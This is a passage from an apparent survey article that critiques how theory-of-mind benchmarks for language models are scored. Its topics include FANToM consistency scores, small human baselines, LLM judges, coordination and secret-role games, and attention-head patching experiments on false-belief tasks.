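The simplest consistency score counts a pair of stories as correct only if the model answers both correctly. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogRSI*, scored models this way on pairs of BigToM stories. The correct answer changes between the two versions in some pairs and stays the same in others. When models had to infer a belief from a character's action, they got about 68% of all pairs right, but only 37% of those in which the answer changes. Guessing would give 25%. A model that overlooks the difference between two versions can still do well on pairs whose answer stays the same, so the two kinds of pair need separate scores.

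### How FANToM works

*FANToM* applies the same principle to conversations that people leave and rejoin. An early OpenAI model wrote the conversations from outlines. Two or three characters start talking, and others come and go for reasons such as a coffee break or a delivery. GPT-4 then identified something a character had missed and wrote a factual question about it.

In one conversation, Kailey fetches coffee while Linda tells David and Sally about her golden retriever. The factual question is what breed Linda's dog is, and it gives rise to six types of question about the characters:

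| Type | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief, free answer | What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? | She doesn't know. |
| Belief, two options | The same question, with a choice of answers | She doesn't know. |
| Answerability, list | Who knows the correct answer to the factual question? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Answerability, yes/no | Does David know the correct answer? | Yes |
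| Information access, list | Linda has a golden retriever. Who knows this? | Linda, David, Sally |
| Information access, yes/no | Does Sally know this? | Yes |

All six question types depend on who heard Linda's remark. If a model answers only some types correctly, *FANToM* treats its successes as "illusory" theory of mind. The benchmark's strict score, All, requires correct answers to every type except the free answer. A stricter version, All*, includes the free answer.

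The yes/no questions are repeated for every character, so passing a set about four people requires at least 11 correct answers: one choice, two lists and eight yes/no answers. Random guessing would succeed about once in 115,000 sets. A model that got each answer right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only 31% of sets.

In June 2023, GPT-4 scored 12.3% on All when given only the relevant part of each conversation, and 26.6% when told to think step by step. In October, the same version scored 4.1% without that instruction, so a report should give the test date as well as the model's name.

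A much smaller model, Flan-T5 XL, had an All score of 53.7% after training on FANToM conversations about other topics. It answered 93.4% of the two-option belief questions correctly and passed about 55% of the sets in each of the other two categories. Its All score is close to the maximum possible with those results, so its errors nearly always fell in the same sets. A model can therefore learn to be consistent by training on a benchmark's own material, and consistency alone does not show that it would infer beliefs well elsewhere.

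### FANToM in 2026

GPT-4's 12.3% is a poor guide to how current systems perform. In a rerun in mid-2026, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4% on All, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60%, compared with 87.5% for people in the original study. The newer models did much better at choosing between two beliefs than at listing who knew something. They tended to leave out people who did know, apparently because nobody in the conversation had explicitly confirmed it, whereas models in 2023 had mostly listed too many people.

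Unlike the original, the rerun used only 174 of the 870 question sets, chosen to preserve the mix of question sets and conversation lengths. The smaller sample should not favour any model, but it makes the scores less precise. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5 runs from about 60% to 74%.

The rerun also used a language model, GPT-5.4 nano, to grade answers in place of the original scoring rules, which searched for particular words and could mark a correct answer wrong if its phrasing was unusual. The new grader may therefore explain some of the rise from 12.3% to 67.4%, but probably not most of it, because most of the questions have fixed answers. Nobody regraded the human answers, so the gap between GPT-5.5 and people may partly reflect the different grading methods. Scoring the same model answers by both methods would show how much the change of grader matters. Some lost marks may also come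 from faulty items, such as the one about Nina and Elena.

Results for later models use other scoring rules. *ABACUS* (2026) tested Kimi K3 at its maximum reasoning effort on two questions about the same person in each of three categories. Kimi got all six right 35.0% of the time. Zheng and colleagues used All* to score Qwen3.5 35B with its reasoning mode off. The model scored 28.0% with a method that marks who witnessed each remark, 10 points more than when they took the most common of nine answers. Repeatedly resampling the stories gave an uncertainty interval of 4.0 to 15.7 points for the difference.

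| Test-taker | What had to be correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Five question types | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.5, mid-2026 | Five question types, with a new grader | 67.4% |
| Kimi K3, October 2026 | Six answers chosen for that study | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, October 2026 | One two-option question | 72.2% |
| Qwen3.5 35B, November 2026 | Six question types | 28.0% |
| People, 2023 | Three question types | 87.5% |

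These FANToM scores cannot be ranked directly against each other. For example, Luna's 72.2% is a weaker result than GPT-5.5's 67.4%, because guessing would have given Luna 50% and GPT-5.5 almost 0%.

### Who the people were

The human score on FANToM comes from 11 computer science students who volunteered. They answered 32 sets between them, with one person per set, and got 28 entirely right. The 95% interval for 28 out of 32 runs from about 72% to 95%. GPT-5.5's true deficit could therefore be anywhere from about 3 to 31 points, even if we ignore that the same few students answered several sets each.

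The students also had an easier task than the models. They answered only the two-option belief question and the two lists, because the researchers considered the yes/no questions redundant after the lists. They are redundant for a careful person, but people make mistakes, and an error rate of just 1% on eight extra questions per set would have lowered the students' score to about 81%. Each student also answered a whole set together and could keep the answers consistent, whereas the models got each question separately, with the conversation included each time.

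Other researchers have since relied on this small study. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a proposal for measuring AI against human abilities, uses 87.5% on FANToM as a threshold for human-level performance. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), another version of the PDDL-MIND paper, compared 87.5% with its method's average of 80.0% on single questions about who knew what. But 87.5% is the All score. The students got 90.6% of single list questions right, so the gap was closer to 11 points than 7.5.

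MMToM-QA has a larger human study. Jin and colleagues recruited 180 people online and tested them on 120 of the benchmark's 600 questions. GPT-4o, with a program to keep track of events, beat the people who had only the text:

| | Beliefs | Goals | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with video and text | 97.5% | 88.5% | 93.0% |
| People with text only | 91.0% | 74.0% | 82.5% |
| People with video only | 73.3% | 64.6% | 68.9% |
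| GPT-4o with text and a program | 91.0% | 85.7% | 88.3% |

GPT-4o's lead comes entirely from questions about goals. The videos show 36 actions on average, so people who had only the text had to keep track of a long series of movements between cupboards. The program gave GPT-4o a list of what the character had seen, although the list was sometimes wrong or incomplete. The 82.5% therefore partly measures memory and patience, and people scored higher with the video, so it is not an upper limit on how well they infer goals. On every question tested with both video and text, most participants chose the labelled answer, so a majority vote would have scored 100%. A fairer test of inference would give people the program's list too.

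In *CoMMET*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) scored people and models by the same rule. Their benchmark has 591 illustrated stories based on tasks for children, with open-ended questions. A story counts as correct only if every answer is right. Eight unpaid volunteers each answered questions on 36 stories. On stories whose text contained all the necessary information, with pictures added, the volunteers scored 81.0%, GPT-5.4 88.0% and Claude Opus 4.7 92.5%.

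Chen and colleagues found that the volunteers sometimes overthought the questions, missed details or answered too briefly. One participant explained that a boy wanted to show somebody his drawing, but lost the mark for not adding that the drawing was in the yellow folder. Someone who understood the boy's intention could easily leave out something so obvious. The volunteers' lower score is therefore weak evidence that they understood the characters less well than the models did. Paying participants and telling them how complete an explanation has to be would make the comparison more informative.

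### Judging free answers

Many errors in marking open-ended answers come from the judge. *FANToM* originally used a program that converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then checked whether it was closer to the correct or the wrong answer. By this measure, Falcon 40B scored 72.1% with step-by-step reasoning and GPT-4 scored 66.7%. When the models chose between two answers to the same questions, Falcon scored 51.7%, about what guessing would get, and GPT-4 scored 80.6%.

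*FANToM* warns that nonsense, such as a string of characters' names, can end up closer to the correct answer. It therefore also reports how many words each answer shares with the label, a measure on which Falcon did much worse than GPT-4. But word overlap penalises correct answers that use different words. *FANToM* reports the two measures separately, so readers can see when they conflict, which they can't do with a single combined score like MovieGraph-ToM's.

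Language models are more flexible judges. To choose one for CoMMET, Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mark the same answers. Any two of them agreed on 94% to 97% of the answers. Human experts then marked answers on which the judges had disagreed:

| Judge | Agreement with people on 89 disputed answers by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Agreement with people on 53 disputed answers by GPT-4o |
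|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29% | 45% |

The judges' high overall agreement mostly reflects easy answers. All 89 disputed Claude answers explained why something happened, and these are the answers for which a benchmark most needs a good judge. The experts did not review answers on which all three judges agreed, so any errors the judges share remain unknown. Small error rates also add up when a model must answer every question about a story correctly to pass. CoMMET's stories have 3.3 questions on average, so if a judge wrongly rejects 3% of correct answers, a perfect model will fail about 10% of the stories.

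A judge may also favour answers from its own family of models, perhaps because their style or reasoning is familiar. Claude Opus agreed with people least often when it marked Claude Haiku's answers. This would fit such a preference, but the percentages don't show whether its errors favoured Haiku, and the two columns cover different questions. GPT-5.4 agreed with people at least as often on GPT-4o's answers as on Claude's.

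Chen and colleagues chose Gemini as the judge, but the check did not include any answers by Gemini models. Gemini had also written the first drafts of the stories, and one of the seven models tested was a Gemini model. That model finished behind Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 on the stories with complete text, so there was no obvious favouritism, but the judge could still have given it a smaller advantage. To measure any such advantage, researchers could have people mark a random sample of answers from every model family, without knowing which model wrote them, and count how often the judge scored too high or too low.

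### A minimum report

A benchmark report should include at least the chance level, an uncertainty interval, results by question type, a consistency score and a human comparison under the same rule. It should also give the test date and describe the grader. Here is an invented example for 200 stories in which one character sees an object move and another misses it. Each story has five two-option questions:

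| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Chance level | 50% per question; 3% for all five |
| Average accuracy | 90% |
| Results by question type | Object's location 98%; who saw the move 95%; belief of the character who saw it 92%; belief of the one who missed it 84%; where that character will look 81% |
| Consistency score | All five correct in 68% of stories (95% interval: 61–74%) |
| Human comparison | 40 paid adults, ten of the same stories each, all five questions: 81% of stories entirely correct (95% interval: 75–86%) |
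| Grader | Exact match with the label; no model-based judge |

The rows other than the average show that this model gets a whole story right less often than people do, and that most of its errors concern the character who missed the move. A reader who saw only the average might think the model had nearly mastered the stories.

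## Testing beyond questions about a story

A score on story questions can't show whether a model uses Priya's belief to decide what to do, even if the model names the right place for her ticket in every version of the story. It also can't show whether the model's answers about beliefs contradict its answers about actions, or whether they come from a procedure that has little to do with minds.

Researchers have therefore looked for other evidence. Games and shared tasks can show whether a model uses what it infers about others. Comparing the model's answers with one another can show whether they fit a single theory of how minds work. Experiments on its internal components can show which computations produce its answers.

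### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues had language models play 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against opponents who never changed their move. Several open models predicted the opponent's next move almost perfectly but still chose rock, paper and scissors about equally often, instead of always playing the winning move. The paper describes this as having literal theory of mind, the ability to predict others' behavior, without functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to it.

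The researchers measure adaptation by regret, the reward that a player misses by not using the best strategy against its actual partner:

regret = Σ (*b*ₜ − *r*ₜ)

Here *b*ₜ is what the best strategy would earn in round *t*, and *r*ₜ is what the player earns. A win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against a fixed opponent, the best strategy earns 1 per round and random play averages 0, so random play has a regret of 1 per round.

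| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

The DeepSeek model, which reasons before it answers, had the opposite problem from Llama. It played almost perfectly but predicted badly when asked. But in rock-paper-scissors, its regret rose to 0.91 against opponents whose moves depended on its own earlier ones, compared with 0.22 for the simple program. It did even worse with such partners in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. It beat the program in a third game, where two players want to make the same choice but disagree on which.

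These results show that a player can predict an opponent's moves without adapting to them, or adapt without predicting them. They are weaker evidence about theory of mind. The simple program learns from past moves and rewards, and nobody would say that it understands its opponent. When the researchers told Llama 3 70B which move the opponent was about to make, the model still had a regret of 0.24 per round. It had nothing left to infer about the opponent, so it was failing to choose a winning reply. Riemer and colleagues would not see the simple program's lack of understanding as an objection, since they care whether behaviour suits the partner, not whether the player explicitly models the partner's mind.

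Some game theorists would defend the models that mixed their moves evenly, because no opponent can exploit that strategy. Riemer and colleagues answer that it protects against the worst possible opponent but gives up easy gains against everyone else, including people, who rarely play perfectly. They accept that prediction is enough for some uses, such as advising a person who will make the decision.

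They also suggest a way to check whether a game requires adaptation: take the best strategy against one partner, use it against another partner drawn at random, and measure the regret. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, paper is the best reply to rock. Its regret per round is 0 if the second opponent also plays rock, 1 if they play paper and 2 if they play scissors, so the average is 1. If the average is close to zero, one strategy works well against every partner, and a good result doesn't show that a model has adapted to anyone.

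### Agreeing on a word without talking

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) presents a game that requires players to think about what their opponent knows, which isn't necessary for beating a fixed opponent. The game relies on Schelling points, choices that people settle on without communicating because each expects the other to settle on them too.

Two copies of the same model see the same four words, in random order, and win if they pick the same one. In one scenario, one copy plays a tailor and the other a surgeon, and the words are "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". The researchers worked out which word the players should choose in three states of knowledge:

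| What the players know | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession. | Stitches | It suits both professions. |
| The tailor knows that the partner is a surgeon. The surgeon knows nothing about the partner. | Scalpel | The surgeon can rely only on their own profession, and the tailor knows what it is. |
| Neither knows the other's profession. | Bicycle | It is the only word unrelated to either profession. |

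Each player also learns from the prompt what the other knows. Fourteen models played 90 games each, covering ten pairs of professions, the three states of knowledge and three styles of prompt. Depending on the style, the model was instructed to reply with only a word, to reason step by step, or to think about what each player knew about the other.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time when at least one player knew the other's profession. When neither knew, it struggled unless the prompt told it to think about the players' knowledge. Most other models reached the expected word in 20% to 30% of games when only one player knew the other's profession. When neither knew, they did so in 10% to 30% of games with the most helpful prompt and almost never with the other two. Two players choosing at random would match on some word in 25% of games, but on the expected word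 in about 6%.

When neither player knew the other's profession, a player's usual mistake was to pick a word from its own profession, which the partner had no reason to choose. The player failed to separate its own knowledge from its partner's, a failure that a question about a story might not reveal. However, each model played only ten games for each combination of prompt and knowledge, and 13 of the 14 models were either small open models or a lightweight version of Gemini.

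Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios and graded the written reasoning, including its own. The grading can't have affected the match rates, because checking whether two words are the same takes no judgment. But writing the scenarios may have helped Gemini, since it had chosen a word to suit both professions and was likely to make the same association when it played. The researchers' explanation of why models failed relies more on Gemini's grades, and they haven't yet measured how often people agree with those grades.

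The researchers determined the expected words through their own analysis. Players don't know how the list was made, and any rule that both happen to follow will let them agree. "Bicycle" also comes first alphabetically, so two players could agree on it without considering what either of them knows. Copies of one model are especially likely to share such habits. Rocca and colleagues plan to pair different models, which would help rule this out, and to run a human comparison, which would show whether people find the expected words as natural as the researchers do.

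### Planning with other people's information

Disagreement over which action is correct is less of a problem if a program can calculate the best one. In *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026) used two existing tasks of this kind and gave the people in them different information.

In the scheduling task, a model must arrange five meetings among five people. Everybody shares their calendar at the start. Two people then learn that an appointment they had thought they could move has to stay where it is, and in some versions only one colleague hears about it. The model reads everything, but it has to produce the best plan according to what one person knows. In one case, the correct answer for a person who has not heard the news is a plan that uses a blocked slot, even though that plan would fail in reality.

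In the household task, agents look for objects and bring them to a goal. The researchers first asked where an agent would go for an object, given what the agent believes. They then let the model direct the whole search. They also asked about beliefs separately, so that a mistake in one answer could not spoil the next:

| | Household: beliefs | Household: where the agent would go | Household: task completed | Calendars: beliefs | Calendars: best plan | Calendars: best plan, beliefs supplied |
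|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71.2% | 87.6% | 95.0% | 100% | 68.9% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 99.4% | 86.2% | 92.5% | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94.7% | 83.9% | 95.0% | 92.8% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 62.8% | 82.1% | 55.0% | 96.2% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 60.3% | 72.5% | 5.0% | 10.7% | 52.0% | 53.5% |

On calendars, Claude inferred every belief correctly but often failed to find the best plan. It did better when given the beliefs, even though it could already infer them, much as a reminder helped the models that Gu and colleagues tested on two-sentence stories. But it still missed the best plan in almost a fifth of cases. GPT-6.1 Sol's failures hardly changed when it was given the beliefs. Those failures and Claude's remaining ones are more likely to be errors in scheduling than in understanding people.

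Gemini's household results look like a clearer case of a model failing to use information it has. It got almost all of the beliefs right but chose the wrong place in 14% of cases, and it made no mistakes when given the beliefs. Some of the questions may also have been unclear, since the four best models all scored between 82% and 88%.

Completing the task is poor evidence that a model has tracked everyone's beliefs. Claude completed 95% of the household tasks but got only 71% of the individual beliefs right when asked. A decision may depend on only one belief, and an agent that searches long enough can make up for a wrong one. Failure is just as hard to interpret. When given the correct beliefs, Qwen3.5 9B named the right place 99% of the time but completed only one of 40 tasks. In 35 of the 40 attempts, it never assigned anyone a job and had the agents explore instead.

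Test-makers can reduce the first problem by checking that a task can't be completed without reasoning about what others know. Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for 300 household tasks in *EnactToM*, formally verifying that each task has a solution and how many layers of knowledge about knowledge it requires.

### Games with secret sides

Some games create hidden ground truth by assigning players secret roles. *AVCORP* (2026) uses a version of the board game Avalon in which three players are Good and two are Evil. The Evil players know everyone's side, while the Good players know only their own and must work out the rest from the discussion. The first side to win three quests wins the game. A Good player who guesses at random which two of the other four players are Evil will pick the right pair one time in six.

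The record shows with certainty who is Evil, but not why a player made a particular remark. *AVCORP* similarly criticizes existing collections of games for marking deceptive statements without connecting them to the speaker's reasons. The other players also can't always infer who is Evil from the discussion. If the Evil players behave exactly as Good ones would, even a perfect reasoner will sometimes accuse the wrong person. It would be fairer to compare an accusation with the probabilities that the evidence supports than with the record, as the ideal observer in MMToM-QA does for goals.

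Winning is even weaker evidence, because a side can win through its opponents' mistakes. Mirakhor (2026) addresses this in AmongUs-X, a benchmark based on the game Among Us, by asking players about their beliefs at fixed points during meetings. Researchers can then compare players' suspicions before and after a liar speaks. The benchmark covers 21 model families and more than 8,700 games. However, asking players whom they suspect may itself prompt them to think about the others' motives.

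Results from these games differ. Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues found in *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* that the largest reasoning models played Avalon well but needed a great deal of computation, and that smaller models derived from them did much worse. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* built two classic psychology experiments into a game about coded messages, and newer reasoning models did significantly worse on them than older models. By November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had watched current models play many rounds of Blood on the Clocktower, a game with a secret evil team. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (2026), he describes them carrying out elaborate joint bluffs and exposing each other's, though with limited long-term strategy. A successful bluff shows that a model can influence other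 players, but the model may be using tactics that would work whatever those players believed.

### Testing whether the answers fit one theory

A theory of mind should support both predicting actions from mental states and inferring mental states from actions. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) argue that both kinds of inference should come from one causal model of how mental states produce behaviour. That model need not be the one humans use. Someone who thought that people always seek out food they dislike would make bad predictions, but those predictions could still be consistent with one another.

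The researchers invented a small world in which they could ask every possible question. A character called Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has a belief about what each container holds, and he likes at least one of the fruits. Combining the possible beliefs, desires and contents gives 243 situations. For each one, they recorded the probability GPT-4o gave to Jason opening the box and the probability it gave to him opening the basket.

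GPT-4o's predictions of Jason's choice were compared with several sets of rules, and they agreed best with the set that combined his beliefs, his desires and the effort of walking. But the test is easy, because the rules predict that he will open the nearby box in 85% of the situations. GPT-4o's predictions agreed less well with a rule that always predicted the box, which is some evidence that it wasn't just choosing the box every time.

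The researchers then moved the same choices to a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, each is action, romance or both, and the character can't find out the genres in advance. Every situation with fruit has a counterpart with films, so one theory should give matching answers. Muchovej and colleagues expected correlations close to 1:

| What GPT-4o had to infer | Correlation between the fruit and film answers | 95% interval |
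|---|---|---|
| The character's beliefs | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.85 |
| The character's action | 0.48 | 0.41 to 0.56 |
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.39 | 0.20 to 0.57 |
| The character's desires | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.27 |

They conclude that GPT-4o has no abstract theory that it applies to both worlds. But the two worlds may not be equivalent. Someone who dislikes oranges can take only an apple from a mixed container, but someone who dislikes action films can't watch only the romantic half of an action romance. Waiting an extra 85 minutes is also a bigger sacrifice than walking 50 steps. A sensible person might therefore apply the same theory to both worlds and predict different choices. Asking people both sets of questions would show how much of the difference comes from the scenarios.

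The third experiment avoids this problem by comparing GPT-4o's answers within a single world. The researchers took its predictions of actions and used Bayes' rule to calculate which mental states it ought to infer from each action:

*P*(mental state | action) ∝ *P*(action | mental state) × *P*(mental state)

They compared the results with the mental states that GPT-4o inferred when asked directly. They also used a more generous test, which accepts any inferred mental state that would lead GPT-4o to predict the action it was meant to explain. Suppose Jason walks to the basket, and GPT-4o infers that he likes both fruits and thinks the box is full of apples. If GPT-4o then predicts that such a person would open the box, its inference fails even this test.

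GPT-4o fell short of the expected near-perfect agreement on both tests, in both worlds. This is the study's best evidence against a single underlying theory because it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of labels. If two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. Muchovej and colleagues go further and call the predictions and inferences unrelated, which imperfect agreement alone would not establish. They deliberately avoided using people as the standard, and without human results, it isn't clear that people would come close to perfect agreement either.

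Muchovej and colleagues tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o and measured the probabilities of its answers, apparently without letting it reason first. They expect other models to have similar trouble. Systems that reason at length could check their predictions against their explanations before answering, so a new experiment is needed before applying the result to them.

Rivière and colleagues found another kind of incoherence, in Olmo2 13B. They changed the last sentence of their passages to be about the character who had moved the object, and who therefore always knew where it was. Olmo2's answer still depended on whether the other character had seen the move. A benchmark with questions only about the character who was away would miss this.

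### Swapping parts between two stories

To find out how a model produces its answers, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked inside Qwen2.5 14B, an open model. It processes text in 48 layers, each with 40 attention heads. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier words to the one the model is working on. The researchers tested all 1,920 heads in the following way:

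1. They gave the model a story in which Alice sees a food truck on one street and misses its move to another, and saved one head's output at the end of the prompt.
2. They gave it a story in which Alice watches the truck move, and replaced that head's output with the saved one.
3. They measured how far the swap shifted the model's preference from one street to the other.
4. They repeated this for every head and many pairs of stories, with swaps in both directions.

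A head could change the answer just by passing on the name of a street. To find heads that do something else, the researchers used pairs of stories with the same correct answer. In one, Alice sees the truck on Elm Avenue and misses its move to Juniper Lane. In the other, she watches it move from Juniper Lane to Elm Avenue. The answer is "Elm Avenue" both times. If swapping in a head's output from the first story makes the model answer "Juniper Lane" in the second, the head must have carried something like "use the old location" rather than the street's name.

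Heads with this effect were mostly in layers 29 to 35. A largely separate group in layers 36 to 46 retrieved the answer itself. The sum of the two groups' effects almost exactly predicted the effect of changing both the answer and Alice's knowledge (a correlation of 0.98). Gemma 2 27B, the other model tested, showed a similar division.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with tasks that don't involve beliefs. In 1990, the psychologist Deborah Zaitchik introduced a "false photograph" task for children, in which a photograph shows a scene that has since changed. In Sahin and colleagues' version, somebody photographs the truck before it moves, and the question is where the truck is in the photograph. They also used short Python programs. After `b = a.copy()`, the variable `b` keeps its old values when `a` changes, but after `b = a`, `b` changes too.

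All three tasks contain a record that may not match the current situation, and largely the same heads detected the mismatch. The sizes of the heads' effects correlated across tasks, at 0.90 between beliefs and code, 0.85 between photographs and code, and 0.76 between beliefs and photographs.

Such correlations show that the same heads matter in each task, but they might still function differently in each. The researchers therefore took the average difference between outdated and up-to-date photographs in 22 of these heads and added it to the heads' output during stories about beliefs. This addition pushed the model towards the other answer slightly more strongly than the corresponding difference from belief stories did. The difference from code had 75% of that effect. The heads thus seem to use a shared signal across tasks, but the transfer was weaker in other directions. On photograph questions,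 for example, the difference from code had only 23% of the effect of the difference from photographs.

These stories all follow three simple plots, each with two possible answers and a single change. Sahin and colleagues also swapped outputs only at the end of the prompt, after Qwen had read that Alice was out of sight. Qwen might use earlier, belief-specific steps to work out that someone out of sight doesn't know about the move, and this method would not isolate them. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether it does.

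### What shared machinery means for theory of mind

The result may mean that the task requires no ability specific to beliefs. If the parts of the model that track a copied Python variable also produce the right answer about Alice, that answer is evidence only of general record-keeping. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* uses two criteria for a valid task from the psychologists François Quesque and Yves Rossetti. The task must require the test-taker to separate another's mental state from their own knowledge, and it must rule out simpler explanations such as learned associations. Qwen separates Alice's outdated view from the present situation. But it does the same for a photograph, which has no mind, so the false-belief story alone doesn't rule out a simpler explanation.

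The other reading is that the model uses general machinery to attribute beliefs. People can count money even though they use the same arithmetic for distances, and the usual definition of theory of mind doesn't require separate machinery. A belief, like a photograph, can keep representing the world as it used to be. A system that detects outdated representations in general, and correctly applies this ability to Alice, has still inferred her belief.

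The first reading is right about the test, though the second may be right about the model. A false-belief score can't distinguish an ability specific to minds from a general one, so anyone claiming the specific ability needs matching stories about photographs or other records. The narrower claim that a model infers beliefs from what characters have seen holds on either reading. It is harder to say whether the model does this the way people do. A region of the human brain, the right temporoparietal junction, responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, which many researchers take as a sign that the brain has a system dedicated to reasoning about minds. But brain scans show where activity occurs, and two systems could carry out similar steps with their parts arranged differently.

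The same distinction applies to attempts to improve models by changing their internal activity. *CoSToM* (2026) locates layers that matter for theory of mind and improves social reasoning and dialogue quality by adjusting their activity. This is useful for building a better conversational system. Showing that the layers are specific to reasoning about minds would also require testing how the adjustment affects answers about photographs and code.

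The two readings make different predictions for situations in which beliefs differ from photographs. A photograph doesn't change, but Alice may hear from a friend that the truck has moved, and the friend may be wrong. Her actions also depend on what she wants as well as what she believes. Most importantly, a belief belongs to a particular person. If Alice missed the move and Bob saw it, a signal that only marks the old location as relevant can't determine which character that location applies to. Sahin and colleagues propose testing stories in which two characters have different information. Olmo2's confusion of one character's knowledge with another's suggests that such stories would be difficult for at least some models. If Qwen kept the two characters apart using the same heads, general machinery would look like a real way of tracking beliefs. If it mixed them up, its success with Alice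 alone would look more like a shortcut that works when only one person can have outdated information.
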